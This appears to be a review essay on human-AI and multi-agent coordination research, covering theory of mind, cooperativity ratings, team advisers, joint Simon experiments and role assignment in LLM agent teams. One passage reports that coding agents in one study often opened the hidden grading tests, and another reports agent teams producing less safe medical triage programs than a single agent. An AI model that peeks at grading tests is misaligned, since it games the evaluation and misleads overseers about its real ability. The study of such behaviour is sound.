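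Participants behaved much the same whichever agent they had. Their paths did not differ, and their choices of target differed only in games with five cows. In those games, people with the rule-based agent made more typical choices than people with the human-sensitive one, while people with the self-trained agent did not differ significantly from either group. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues take this as a sign that people adapt well to different partners. If so, an agent's human-likeness may matter more for people's effort than for their behavior, but the study did not measure effort.

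*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) shows *Overcooked* players a forecast of the agent's next moves. Arrows pointing right, right and up, for example, might mean that the agent is about to put an ingredient in the top-left pot. The forecast can make the agent more predictable without improving its cooking or its model of the person, which makes the effect of predictability easier to study.

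### How cooperative does the partner seem?

Zhang and colleagues used a single statement to measure whether people felt understood. Attig and colleagues developed two longer questionnaires for rating a human or AI partner on a scale from 1 to 6.

The *Perceived Cooperativity Scale* covers how a partner behaves during one task. Its 14 statements include "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." Others concern whether the partner was predictable, responded to guidance and knew its limits. The *Teaming Perception Scale* has nine statements about whether the partners felt like a team and what the respondent and the partner each contributed. Answers to the statements about the respondent's own contribution were not very consistent with one another, so scores for that part are less reliable.

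In a test of the questionnaires, 94 students played the card game Hanabi with another person and with two AI agents. Hanabi players can't see their own cards and rely on a few permitted hints, so each has to consider what the other knows. One agent followed rules based on human play. The other had learned by playing with the first, and agents trained this way often fail with new partners.

On the cooperativity scale, people gave human partners an average of 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learning agent 2.4. The rule-based agent scored much closer to human partners than to the learning agent. After playing but before giving their ratings, participants learned whether each partner was human, and this knowledge could explain part of the small advantage human partners had over the rule-based agent.

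Attig and colleagues expected the learning agent to get low ratings because its play would be harder to understand. But they also expected it to make more mistakes with unfamiliar partners, so people may have been rating its competence instead. Across their studies, perceived cooperativity correlated more strongly with perceived competence than with any other measure (0.74 on average, and highest for human partners at 0.84), so people apparently find it hard to see a partner who plays badly as cooperative.

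A high cooperativity score also doesn't require a partner with theory of mind. Attig and colleagues had 133 drivers use the scale to rate a Tesla trip planner, which recommends routes and charging stops. The scale gave consistent results, even though the team considered the planner too much like a tool to be a teammate and so did not use the teaming scale.

### Advisers that track what a team knows

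An AI system can also help a human team without doing any of the task itself. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) to build AI advisers that watch the team, infer what its members know and intend, and suggest how they could work together better.

In *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which 113 teams of three searched a damaged building in the game *Minecraft* for victims. Each member had an assigned role and some information that the others lacked. The medic could identify injuries, the engineer knew which rooms might collapse, and the transporter could detect victims from a distance. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI advisers.

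The AI advisers could see what each player had seen, so an adviser might recognise that the medic was unknowingly heading for a dangerous room. The advisers also received survey results and a profile of each player. The profile rated the player's task potential, based partly on gaming experience and sense of direction, and teamwork potential, based partly on attitudes to working in groups.

Bendell and colleagues report that the AI advisers had a strong positive effect on teams with low potential. But the evidence for the weakest teams may rest on very few comparisons. Only 53 teams were either low on both kinds of potential or high on both. If these were spread evenly across the conditions, about seven had no adviser, and only some of those seven were low on both.

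Even if the benefit is real, the experiment can't show that theory of mind caused it. All six AI advisers were designed to have theory of mind and received the same profiles, so there was no similar adviser without these features for comparison. An adviser that can see what all three players have seen also has useful information to pass on, even if it doesn't model their beliefs.

*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports that interventions helped when they gave objective information to the right person at the right time. Messages meant only to motivate people made teams perform worse. This suggests that the information mattered, but it doesn't rule out that theory of mind also helped, because choosing the right person and moment may require some idea of what each player knows.

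*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a summary by the researchers, reports that AI advice could be particularly valuable to weaker teams, but that teams with higher potential performed better and viewed their advisers more positively. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) also found more positive perceptions among teams with higher potential. People on a successful team may partly credit the adviser, just as Attig's participants seem to have judged cooperation partly by competence. A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings could therefore overlook the teams that the adviser helps most.

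Gurney thinks the advisers made valuable contributions but that their theory of mind was largely redundant, because teams could do well without much social interaction. The players could also share information themselves, over a voice link and by placing markers that appeared on a shared map, so the engineer could warn the medic about a dangerous room before an adviser needed to.

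## Does skill at reading other minds help when the partner is an AI?

It isn't clear that people do better when an AI partner models them, but they do have to model the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a physics problem needs some idea of what information it has and lacks, and when its answer might be wrong.

Two 2021 papers, one by Ben Weidmann and David Deming and the other by Christoph Riedl and colleagues, found that theory of mind predicts how well people do in human teams but not how well they do alone.

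In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tested whether the same is true of people who work with a language model. They contrast the model with a notebook, which also helps people think but doesn't produce text of its own. A language model produces new text that its user can't fully predict, so working with one may be more like working with a teammate.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

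The data came from an experiment that Chang, Anderson and Hofman published in 2025, with 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone, and some then answered three more. After that, they answered nine questions with a chatbot's help. The experimenters randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B.

Riedl and Weidmann used *item response theory*, a method from exam design that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They gave each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI:

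$$P(\text{correct alone}) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$$

$$P(\text{correct with AI}) = \sigma(\kappa_i - \beta_j - \gamma_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s ability when working alone, and $\kappa_i is their ability with AI. $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is how much the AI changes that difficulty. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 per cent, 1 becomes 73 per cent and −1 becomes 27 per cent.

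Suppose Nina has an ability of 0.5 when working alone and faces a question with a difficulty of 1.5. The difference is −1, so she has a 27 per cent chance of getting it right. If her ability with AI is 1.5 and the AI lowers the difficulty to 0.5, the difference is 1 and her chance rises to 73 per cent.

Working alone, people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. They put the gains at 29 and 23 points in an earlier version of the analysis (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), so the exact figures depend on the statistical model.

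People's ability alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34, so those who did best alone were likely, but far from certain, to do best with AI. But three questions are very few for measuring someone's ability, and among people who answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64. The two abilities still seem to differ, but perhaps by less than the main figure suggests.

People who performed worse alone gained more from the AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that it reduced the variance in ability by 59 per cent, which is a reduction of about 35 per cent in standard deviation. Part of this reduction is a ceiling effect, because people who already got most questions right had less room to improve.

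### Did people just copy the answers?

A person could gain a lot from GPT-4o by accepting whatever it said. The benefit from Llama is harder to explain this way, because Llama alone did worse than the average person. People also improved on questions that their model, working alone, got wrong at least half the time, though the model could still have given some of them the right answer.

Better evidence comes from questions that both the person and the model would probably have got wrong alone. On these, pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by relying on whichever partner was more accurate on each question. This advantage is small, but copying can't easily explain it.

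Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people judged book and beer reviews or answered logic questions. Some of them saw an AI system's answer with its confidence and usually an explanation, but could not reply to it. On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Being able to question an AI may therefore help people avoid its mistakes. But the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only reason their results differ.

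### Scoring theory of mind from prompts

Riedl and Weidmann looked for signs of theory of mind in what participants wrote to the chatbot, rather than giving them a test. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2023) had used a similar approach, estimating theory of mind from the messages of 29 human teams.

GPT-4.1 gave each person a score from 0 to 5 based on everything they had written about a question. People would get credit for giving the AI information it couldn't otherwise have, such as that they were beginners in physics, and for asking it whether it might be wrong. Their score suffered if they wrote "answer this question" without including the question, or typed a few keywords as if into a search engine.

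The scoring instructions also gave credit for saying hello and thank you, which may show only good manners. Riedl and Weidmann therefore repeated the scoring with a narrower definition that left out rapport and covered only reasoning about what the AI knew and could do.

To check the scores, they had 32 people rate 120 of the conversations. Individual raters hardly agreed with each other (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), although averages over about five raters were fairly reliable. GPT-4.1's agreement with those averages was 0.42. Ratings by several language models, with several versions of the instructions, were much more consistent with each other. The scores therefore probably don't depend on the quirks of one model, but the models could all be wrong in the same way about what theory of mind looks like in a prompt.

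### What the scores predicted

People whose prompts showed more theory of mind did better with AI. Each extra point on the theory-of-mind scale was associated with 0.65 more on the ability scale when they worked with AI than when they worked alone. An increase of 0.65 would raise an even chance of answering a question correctly to about 66 per cent.

The estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95 per cent range runs from 0.02 to 1.26, and it includes zero under some other reasonable starting assumptions. Theory of mind was also positively associated with solo performance (0.40), but that range also includes zero, so the study neither established nor ruled out a link with solo performance.

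The narrower definition gave a larger figure, 1.53, with a range clearly above zero. But people's scores varied much less under this definition. By a rough calculation, a typical difference between two people corresponded to about 0.6 on the ability scale under both definitions. The result still suggests that politeness wasn't responsible for the link.

Theory of mind also predicted the quality of the AI's replies, which GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 5 for how much they would help someone answer the question. People who had scored higher for theory of mind on their other questions got better replies. The same person tended to get better replies on questions where their prompts showed more theory of mind than usual. Ability alone made no difference to the replies.

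These people might have had more practice with chatbots. Riedl and Weidmann reject this explanation because a person's experience doesn't change from one question to the next, while the quality of the replies rose and fell with the person's score. That is a reasonable answer for changes within a person, but experience could still partly explain the differences between people.

### Does a good prompt need mind-reading?

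The experiment did not randomly assign people to think harder about what the AI knew, so the link may not be causal. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that a clear prompt might get a good reply whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI.

They tried to rule this out by controlling for the prompts' length, number of spelling mistakes, and complexity and concreteness of wording, and the link with theory of mind became stronger. But these measures are weak evidence of whether a prompt contained the information needed to answer the question, since a short, well-spelled prompt can still leave out, for example, the mass of a falling object.

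Another result in the same analysis suggests that people could do well without much thought. The more their prompts departed from the wording of the original question, the worse the AI's replies were, and this pattern was statistically much clearer than the one for theory of mind. Someone who pasted in the whole question gave the AI the information required without having to consider what information it lacked.

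Causation could also run in the other direction, from the AI's replies to the person's score, because GPT-4.1 scored all of a person's messages about a question together, including those written after the AI had replied. A good explanation from the AI might prompt the person to say thank you or ask a thoughtful follow-up question, and either would raise their score. Scoring only the first message would avoid this.

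Researchers could also measure people's theory of mind before they use the AI, for example with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of their eyes. They could then randomly assign some people to consider what the AI needs to know before each prompt, and others to paste in the question unchanged. If the first group did no better, the skill that matters would probably be giving complete information.

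GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are also old models, released in 2024. Current models would probably answer most of these questions correctly from the pasted text. Riedl and Weidmann expect collaborative skill to matter more as models improve, because in their data it helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. That may hold for open-ended work, where the user has to explain what they want. On multiple-choice questions, though, the user's skill can add little if the model is almost always right.

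### Who adapts to whom?

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that the person adapts to the AI in these conversations but the AI doesn't adapt to the person. They infer this because each person's benefit from the AI was about the same on easy and hard questions, after accounting for the benefit that everyone got. If both partners were modelling each other, some people should have benefited unusually on particular kinds of question.

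This evidence is indirect. The test could reliably detect only fairly large differences of this kind, and an AI that adapted equally well to everyone might not produce them. Riedl and Weidmann also did not examine whether the models changed their explanations for different people. GPT-4o presumably gave simpler explanations to people who said they were beginners, but it may have been worse at recognizing beginners who didn't say so.

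Researchers have proposed training AI systems to respond to what users know and misunderstand, rather than only to be more accurate alone. In their simulations, people who would have been right alone ended up wrong with GPT-4o on 8.6 per cent of questions. GPT-4o could answer the question correctly in nearly two thirds of these cases, so a more accurate model wouldn't have helped, but a more responsive one might have detected that its explanation had confused the user. Some of the apparent harm may not be real, because the simulations compare two answers that both vary by chance.

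Nobody has yet tested the proposal on this task. A responsive AI might make the user's own theory of mind less important. If the AI asked for the missing mass, for example, a user who hadn't thought to include it would do as well as one who had. Riedl and Weidmann raise the opposite possibility, that more responsive models could widen the gap between users.

### Do people keep track of a machine's task?

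Psychologists have also studied whether people track a machine's part in a task as they track a human partner's. They use the *joint Simon task*, which measures differences in reaction time.

In the ordinary version, one person presses a left button for a green dot and a right button for a red one. The dot can appear on either side of the screen. Only its colour determines the correct button, but people respond faster when the dot is on the same side as that button. If they have only one button and respond to only one colour, this effect usually disappears.

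The Simon effect, a slower response to a dot on the side opposite one's button, is usually absent when a person working alone responds to only one colour with one button. In 2003 Natalie Sebanz, Günther Knoblich and Wolfgang Prinz found that it returned when a second person sat alongside and responded to the other colour, though the first person's task was the same. They concluded that people represent their partner's action as if it were their own, so a dot on the partner's side activates the partner's response and slows the person's own response. *Inter-brain ERPs alignment during a joint Simon task* (Miti, Toppi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the partners don't need to coordinate to do well.

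If people do this only with other people, the effect should disappear with a machine. Some early results fitted this prediction. *Joint Simon effects for non-human co-actors* (Stenzel and Liepelt, 2015) describes an experiment in which the effect appeared when the partner was a human hand on a screen but not when it was a wooden one. In another experiment, the effect appeared with the wooden hand after participants had watched a clip of Pinocchio behaving like a person.

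Beliefs seemed to matter with robots too. In *When Humanoid Robots Become Human-Like Interaction Partners* (Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues, 2012), people shared the task with a humanoid robot. The researchers told some participants that the robot worked in a human-like way, inspired by biology, and others that it was a purely deterministic machine. The effect appeared only in the first group.

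In other experiments, people responded to machines much as they do to people. In one pair, some participants talked with a robot before the task, which should have made it seem more human. The conversation made no difference, and the joint Simon effect was about as large with the robot as with a person. *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot* (Strait, Lier and colleagues, 2020) found the effect with a small humanoid robot in Germany, the American Midwest and on the border between Mexico and the United States.

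Results with computers conflict as well. *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors* found the effect both when participants believed they had a human partner and when they had a computer. In an earlier experiment it describes, a computer always produced the partner's responses, but the effect appeared only when participants believed the partner was human.

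The effect may not require a partner. It has appeared when people did their half of the task next to a ticking metronome or a Japanese waving cat figurine. One explanation is that any nearby event that resembles a person's own action makes them think of their button as the left or right one, which is enough to bring back the conflict between the button's side and the dot's side.

Stenzel and Liepelt tested human hands, wooden hands, waving cats and scrambled patterns as on-screen partners. The effect was as large with the non-human partners as with the human ones, and it was larger when the partner responded in turn than when it moved continuously. A machine's behavior may therefore matter more than its appearance, although the human and non-human partners in these experiments were all only pictures.

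The social explanation still has support. *A four-level meta-analysis and review of the joint Simon effect* combined 274 results from 80 studies with 7,042 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It concludes that the effect at least partly reflects how people represent their partner. *To Merge or not* cites studies in which the effect was stronger between close friends and when people believed their partner was acting intentionally, though it notes one conflicting study.

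Even the social part need not involve theory of mind. *Vicarious representation* argues that a person only has to notice that a dot calls for an action from their partner, without considering what the partner believes or wants. It points out that autistic people show the effect too. That is weak evidence by itself, since many autistic people can reason about other minds, but the argument doesn't depend on it. People may also represent less of a partner's task than Sebanz and colleagues proposed. *No evidence for shared representations of task sets in joint task switching* did not find shared representations when two people switched between tasks.

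The joint Simon effect is a difference in reaction times that comes from a conflict between two responses, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the pair is working better. Strait and colleagues nevertheless describe it as suggesting that people work more effectively with human-like robots. Describing a robot as human-like might make people keep closer track of its task, but designers would need evidence that this improved the work before they did it.

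## Do teams of AI agents divide roles as people do?

People often adapt to their AI partner, which can make it hard to tell how well the AI is doing its part. A team of only AI agents has no person to compensate, and researchers can run it thousands of times. They can use these teams to test whether assigned roles and theory of mind improve coordination between agents, but not how a person would respond to the same behaviour.

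### Naming a coordinator

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which up to sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small programs together. In one task, different agents held the four parts of the specification. In another, the program was a chain of steps, and each agent wrote one or more of them. Any agent could message any other.

In some teams, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator. The other agents did not see this, and nothing forced messages to go through the coordinator. If the label had worked, the coordinator should have become a hub for the team's messages. Destefanis and Aste looked for channels between two agents that carried significantly more of an agent's messages than if the agent had spread them evenly. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the first task and 2 among 1,077 on the second. No hub formed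 in teams with or without a named coordinator.

However, this test is quite strict. In its usual form, for an agent with seven possible partners, it counts a channel only if the channel carries at least about 39 per cent of the messages the agent sends or receives, compared with an even share of 14 per cent. The test would therefore have missed a coordinator that received twice an even share of every other agent's messages.

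The success rates are more convincing. Destefanis and Aste gave two agents contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid, so someone had to resolve the conflict. In the main runs, agents could open the hidden tests used for grading, and often did, so the researchers repeated the eight-agent version without access to the tests. The published counts add up to 69 successes in 91 runs for teams without a coordinator and 69 in 93 for teams with one. These figures don't measure only how well the agents resolved the conflict, because a team that resolved it could still fail by choosing the wrong rule.

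A coordinator might be useful for making sure that steps written by different agents fit together. In an eight-step program for producing invoices, one step was specified to pass the tax on unrounded, and the next to round everything once at the end. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine out of ten runs, because a single agent wrote both steps. In teams of eight, different agents wrote the two steps, and all ten runs failed. The agents discussed rounding every time, but none was responsible for making the two steps fit together. These teams had no coordinator, so it is uncertain whether one would have helped.

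### Leaders that emerge

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned no roles in most of their teams. Agents running on Qwen3.8-27B spent up to 12 hours on a problem, such as making a piece of code faster, and could share notes on a forum. In 149 of 707 runs, agents posted at least eight instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of those 149 runs.

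The researchers read one of those five runs in full. Five agents were trying to locate the source of groundwater pollution, and each could test one possible answer every two minutes. Agent 4 found a promising region, and eight minutes later agent 2 thanked it and divided up the search. For about five hours, agent 2 assigned tests by name, ruled out directions for the whole team and settled a disagreement by running a deciding test itself. It gave 31 of the 56 instructions to named teammates.

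The others did what it asked. One teammate read its assignment, announced that it was starting and submitted the test within five minutes. But after agents 2 and 4 wasted a turn by testing the same answer, agent 2 told agent 4 to wait. Agent 4 spent about fifty minutes mostly waiting, and agent 2 then took over the step that agent 4 had been waiting to do.

The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 while agent 2 was organising the work, and to 73.05 in the five hours after it stopped. The team came fourth out of ten teams of the same size. One run isn't enough to tell whether the leader helped, but it shows that a language model can take on an emergent role that its teammates accept, and that the leader doesn't have to be the agent that made the discovery.

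The rarity of such leaders is harder to interpret. Every agent had the whole problem, and the team's score was that of its best answer. The prompt described the agents as "independently attacking this exact task". Unlike two people carrying a table, each agent could finish alone, so the team had little need for a leader.

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work and received all the reports. The managed teams did worse than both teams with a forum and agents working alone. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it. Because the experiment removed the forum as well as adding a manager, a test of teams with both would be needed to tell which change lowered performance.

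### A safety lead

An assigned role made a large difference in one experiment. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had teams of AI agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. By a rough calculation, catching 95 per cent would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour.

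Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers tested five models and measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's, by about 1 to 59 percentage points depending on the model.

In some teams, the manager had to appoint one coder as safety lead. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, including other coders' work. Having a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points compared with ordinary teams. The gain was 79 points with Mythos Preview and zero with Opus 4.1.

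The researchers also tried telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem, wherever it came from. This did not reliably help, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others could also act. In ordinary teams, agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a problem they found. Differences in testing, finding harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 76 per cent of the safety lead's benefit. This isn't a causal estimate, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not these behaviours.

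The lead may also have given safety more weight relative to cost. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, so a higher safety score doesn't mean a better program. But emphasising safety can't be the whole explanation, because telling every coder about it had much less effect.

On a second task, in which teams built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views, a safety lead raised the safety score by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A lead combined with a written safety specification raised it by 8.5 points. Ordinary teams already scored about 75 out of a practical maximum of 90, so there was less to gain. Still, a single agent scored 12 points higher than ordinary teams, so a lead alone missed most of the available improvement.

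### Why did one label work and another fail?

The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. The coordinator experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with the same model the safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 16 percentage points.

The roles themselves differed more. The coordinator had a title but no specific result to achieve and no authority over the others' work, and its teammates didn't know about the title. The safety lead had a specific result to achieve and permission to change whatever stood in the way. Permission alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the coders who shared responsibility for safety had it too. One agent may need both the authority and a job that would otherwise belong to nobody.

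This fits the evidence from human pairs, where assigned roles seem to work better when the task gives people a reason for them. But the experiments being compared measured different things. Srinivasan and colleagues did not check whether the safety lead became a hub, and the lead might have done its job by editing files without sending many messages. The invoice program would be a good place to test the explanation, by giving some teams a coordinator in name only and others a coordinator who is responsible for making the steps fit together and has permission to change them.

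Roles can also change how agents behave without improving the result. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), agents solved maths problems in roles such as planner and executor. With roles, every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12 per cent of first rounds, compared with at least 85 per cent without them, so the roles stopped agents from all doing the same job. But the team's first answer was no better with roles. When the researchers removed the roles, they also asked every agent for its current best answer, which probably explains some of the change in behaviour.

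### When both agents wait

Agents can avoid getting in each other's way if they are assigned roles or if each predicts what the other will do. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second approach can fail even when both agents reason about each other.

Suppose Ana and Ben, the cooks from the earlier examples, are both carrying onions to a pot with room for only one cook beside it. On the levels of nested reasoning described there, a level-0 cook steps forward, a level-1 cook waits because it expects its partner to step forward, and a level-2 cook steps forward because it expects its partner to wait.

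If Ana and Ben are both level 1, each keeps expecting the other to go, so both keep waiting. If both are level 2, each expects the other to wait, so both go and collide. They get past each other only if one goes and the other waits, which happens when their levels differ by exactly one.

Mu and colleagues tested this with agents running on Llama-3.3-70B. In the simplest game, two agents chose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds and earned five points whenever their choices differed. Each game began with the agents making the same choice. A level-0 agent then switched, while a level-1 agent repeated its choice because it expected its partner to switch. The agents also made soup in a symmetrical version of *Overcooked* with a limit of 100 steps. The table averages over which agent played first.

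| Levels of the two agents | Points in the choice game (maximum 75) | Steps to make the soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 50 |

More theory of mind is not always better. Two level-2 agents scored no higher in the choice game than two agents that ignored each other, and a level-1 agent did well or badly depending on its partner.

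Another agent in the same study works out its partner's level. It predicts what a level-0, a level-1 and a level-2 partner would each do, counts how often each prediction is wrong, and acts on the most accurate one so far. In the choice game, it scored 70 to 75 with partners at any fixed level. With a copy of itself it scored 0, because both agents switched predictions in the same way at the same time. A version that chose among the predictions partly at random scored about 68 with its copy, because the randomness eventually made the two agents behave differently.

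Knowing that its partner is a copy doesn't necessarily help an agent either. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents coordinated worse when the researchers told them their partner was an identical instance of themselves, even though the two had different roles in the game.

It is uncertain how often this matters outside such games. The agents couldn't communicate, and nothing in the situation favoured one over the other. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the agents' choices more random, some mismatched pairs scored as much as 66, and one matched pair scored only 46.5. People can also solve the problem more simply, by saying "after you" or following a rule that whoever is closer goes first. Assigning roles to Ana and Ben would also work, and neither would have to work out how deeply the other was thinking.

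### Observing, sharing or predicting

The agents in the choice game had to predict their partners because both moved at the same time. In most work, an agent can also watch its partner or find out what its partner has seen. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested these separately with two agents doing 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen. One agent played a robot and the other a human, but the same language model ran both. The agents could not message each other.

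The researchers switched three features on or off and tested all eight combinations with four models. With *observing*, an agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room. With *sharing*, agents in the same room pooled what they knew about where objects were, but not their plans. With *predicting*, an agent had to name its partner's next action before choosing its own. The table shows six of the combinations for DeepSeek V3.2, the model with the highest success rate. Wasted effort is the share of actions spent moving things unnecessarily.

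| Features switched on | Tasks completed | Simulator steps | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 3,857 | 38.2% |
| Observing | 83.6% | 3,112 | 28.1% |
| Sharing | 82.2% | 2,951 | 34.8% |
| Observing and sharing | 82.4% | 2,794 | 27.5% |
| Predicting | 75.2% | 5,486 | 35.0% |
| All three | 80.0% | 3,551 | 27.0% |

Letting the agents observe each other reduced wasted effort for all four models. Sharing mostly saved time, by up to 25 per cent, but it made the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, less successful unless the agents could also observe each other. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that, when objects appeared in new places, this model failed to infer that its partner had moved them.

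Predicting lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Even the best predictor got the type of next action (such as picking something up) right only about 35 per cent of the time. Yet wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents weren't mainly duplicating each other's work. They may have left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them, as when Ana and Ben both wait at the pot.

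This is evidence against making a poor predictor commit to a guess before every action, not against prediction in general. The agent in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* did better with human players when it acted on its predictions, though in a much smaller kitchen with fewer things to predict. In the 16 comparisons here, switching on prediction also lengthened the prompt and added a description of the partner's abilities, and either could have affected the results. The researchers ran each combination only once, but a drop in 15 of the 16 is unlikely to be chance.

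The two agents also settled into different roles. The robot completed slightly more than half of the subtasks and usually finished first, leaving the "human" to work alone. Only the "human" could clean, fill or switch on objects, and these jobs often had to wait until an object was in the right place. Combining observing with sharing shortened the time the "human" spent working alone. The prompts presented the "human" as the one who assigned the task, so its abilities may not be the only reason for the division of roles. A real person left to finish the job might call the robot back.

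### Groups of people and groups of models

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports one of the few experiments that give people and AI agents the same task, a number-guessing game. Each member of a group picks a number without talking to the others, and the group tries to make the total match a hidden target. After each round, members learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

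Roles help in this game because everyone gets the same feedback. If three players are 12 short of the target and each adds 12, they overshoot by 24, but if only one adds 12, they hit it. Groups of people tend to develop such roles, with some members reacting more than others, and they improve from one game to the next. Groups of language models kept changing their numbers, overreacted to feedback and learned little between games. They also gained little or nothing from knowing how far off they were, which helped people considerably. Even when the models did as well as people, they coordinated differently.

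*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) also found that coordination and emergent leadership were noticeably weaker in teams of language models than in human teams. The study's models are now old, and newer ones might do better.

Part of the difference may arise because most of these experiments used copies of one model. Roles that emerge in human pairs often start from a difference between the partners, and copies differ only in what they have seen and what their prompts contain. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) supports this. Across 208 runs without assigned roles, groups that mixed different models developed more varied behaviour than groups of a single model, while agents working alone showed almost no such variation.

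A person and an AI system differ far more than two copies of a model do, so roles might emerge more easily between them. But a person may be less willing than an AI agent to accept the resulting role. Agent 4 agreed to stand by for fifty minutes and then let agent 2 take its turn, which a human colleague would be unlikely to do without asking why.

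## Who should lead when a person works with an AI assistant, and should the roles change?

People working with an AI assistant usually decide what to do and leave most of the detail to the assistant. But many also take over part of the work, hand it back, or let the assistant choose the plan. There are good reasons to allow these changes in role, although researchers have hardly tested whether they improve the result. There are also good reasons for people to keep the final say over the work's purpose, even when the assistant is better at the rest.

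### How people divide the work now

In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) asked students on a data visualisation course how they saw their own role and the AI's. Many said that they made the decisions and the AI carried them out. One described the AI as "a very efficient but sometimes incorrect employee of mine". Others had the AI generate content and then evaluated it themselves. Some described a more equal partnership in which each helped the other.

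In one study, researchers randomly assigned 42 students to think before consulting a small AI model that made frequent mistakes, to check its output against course materials, or to use it freely. By the end, those who had to think first trusted the model less than those who used it freely. But the groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about how the students and the AI divided and coordinated their work. Such instructions may therefore make people warier of an assistant without changing who does what, though with so few students, the study could have missed a moderate change.

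*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read each session, listed the main decisions and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

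Claude took about 16 actions after each message from the user in sessions where it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions. It took about 12 actions per message for people who seemed to be experts in the subject, compared with five for those who seemed to be novices. Leading an agent well may partly mean giving it instructions that let it work alone for longer. But Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the work after the sessions, and experts may differ from novices in other ways.

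People also seem to lead differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, at about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They apparently approved less in advance and stepped in when something looked wrong.

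*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most from the researchers' own company. The developers set rules before giving an agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Some found the agent's code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, which is safe only if the tests cover whatever could go wrong.

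### What happens when people change roles

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players chose before every move whether to be the "brain" or the "hand". The brain chose which type of piece to move, such as a knight, and the hand chose the move itself. Maia, a chess program that imitates human play, took the other role.

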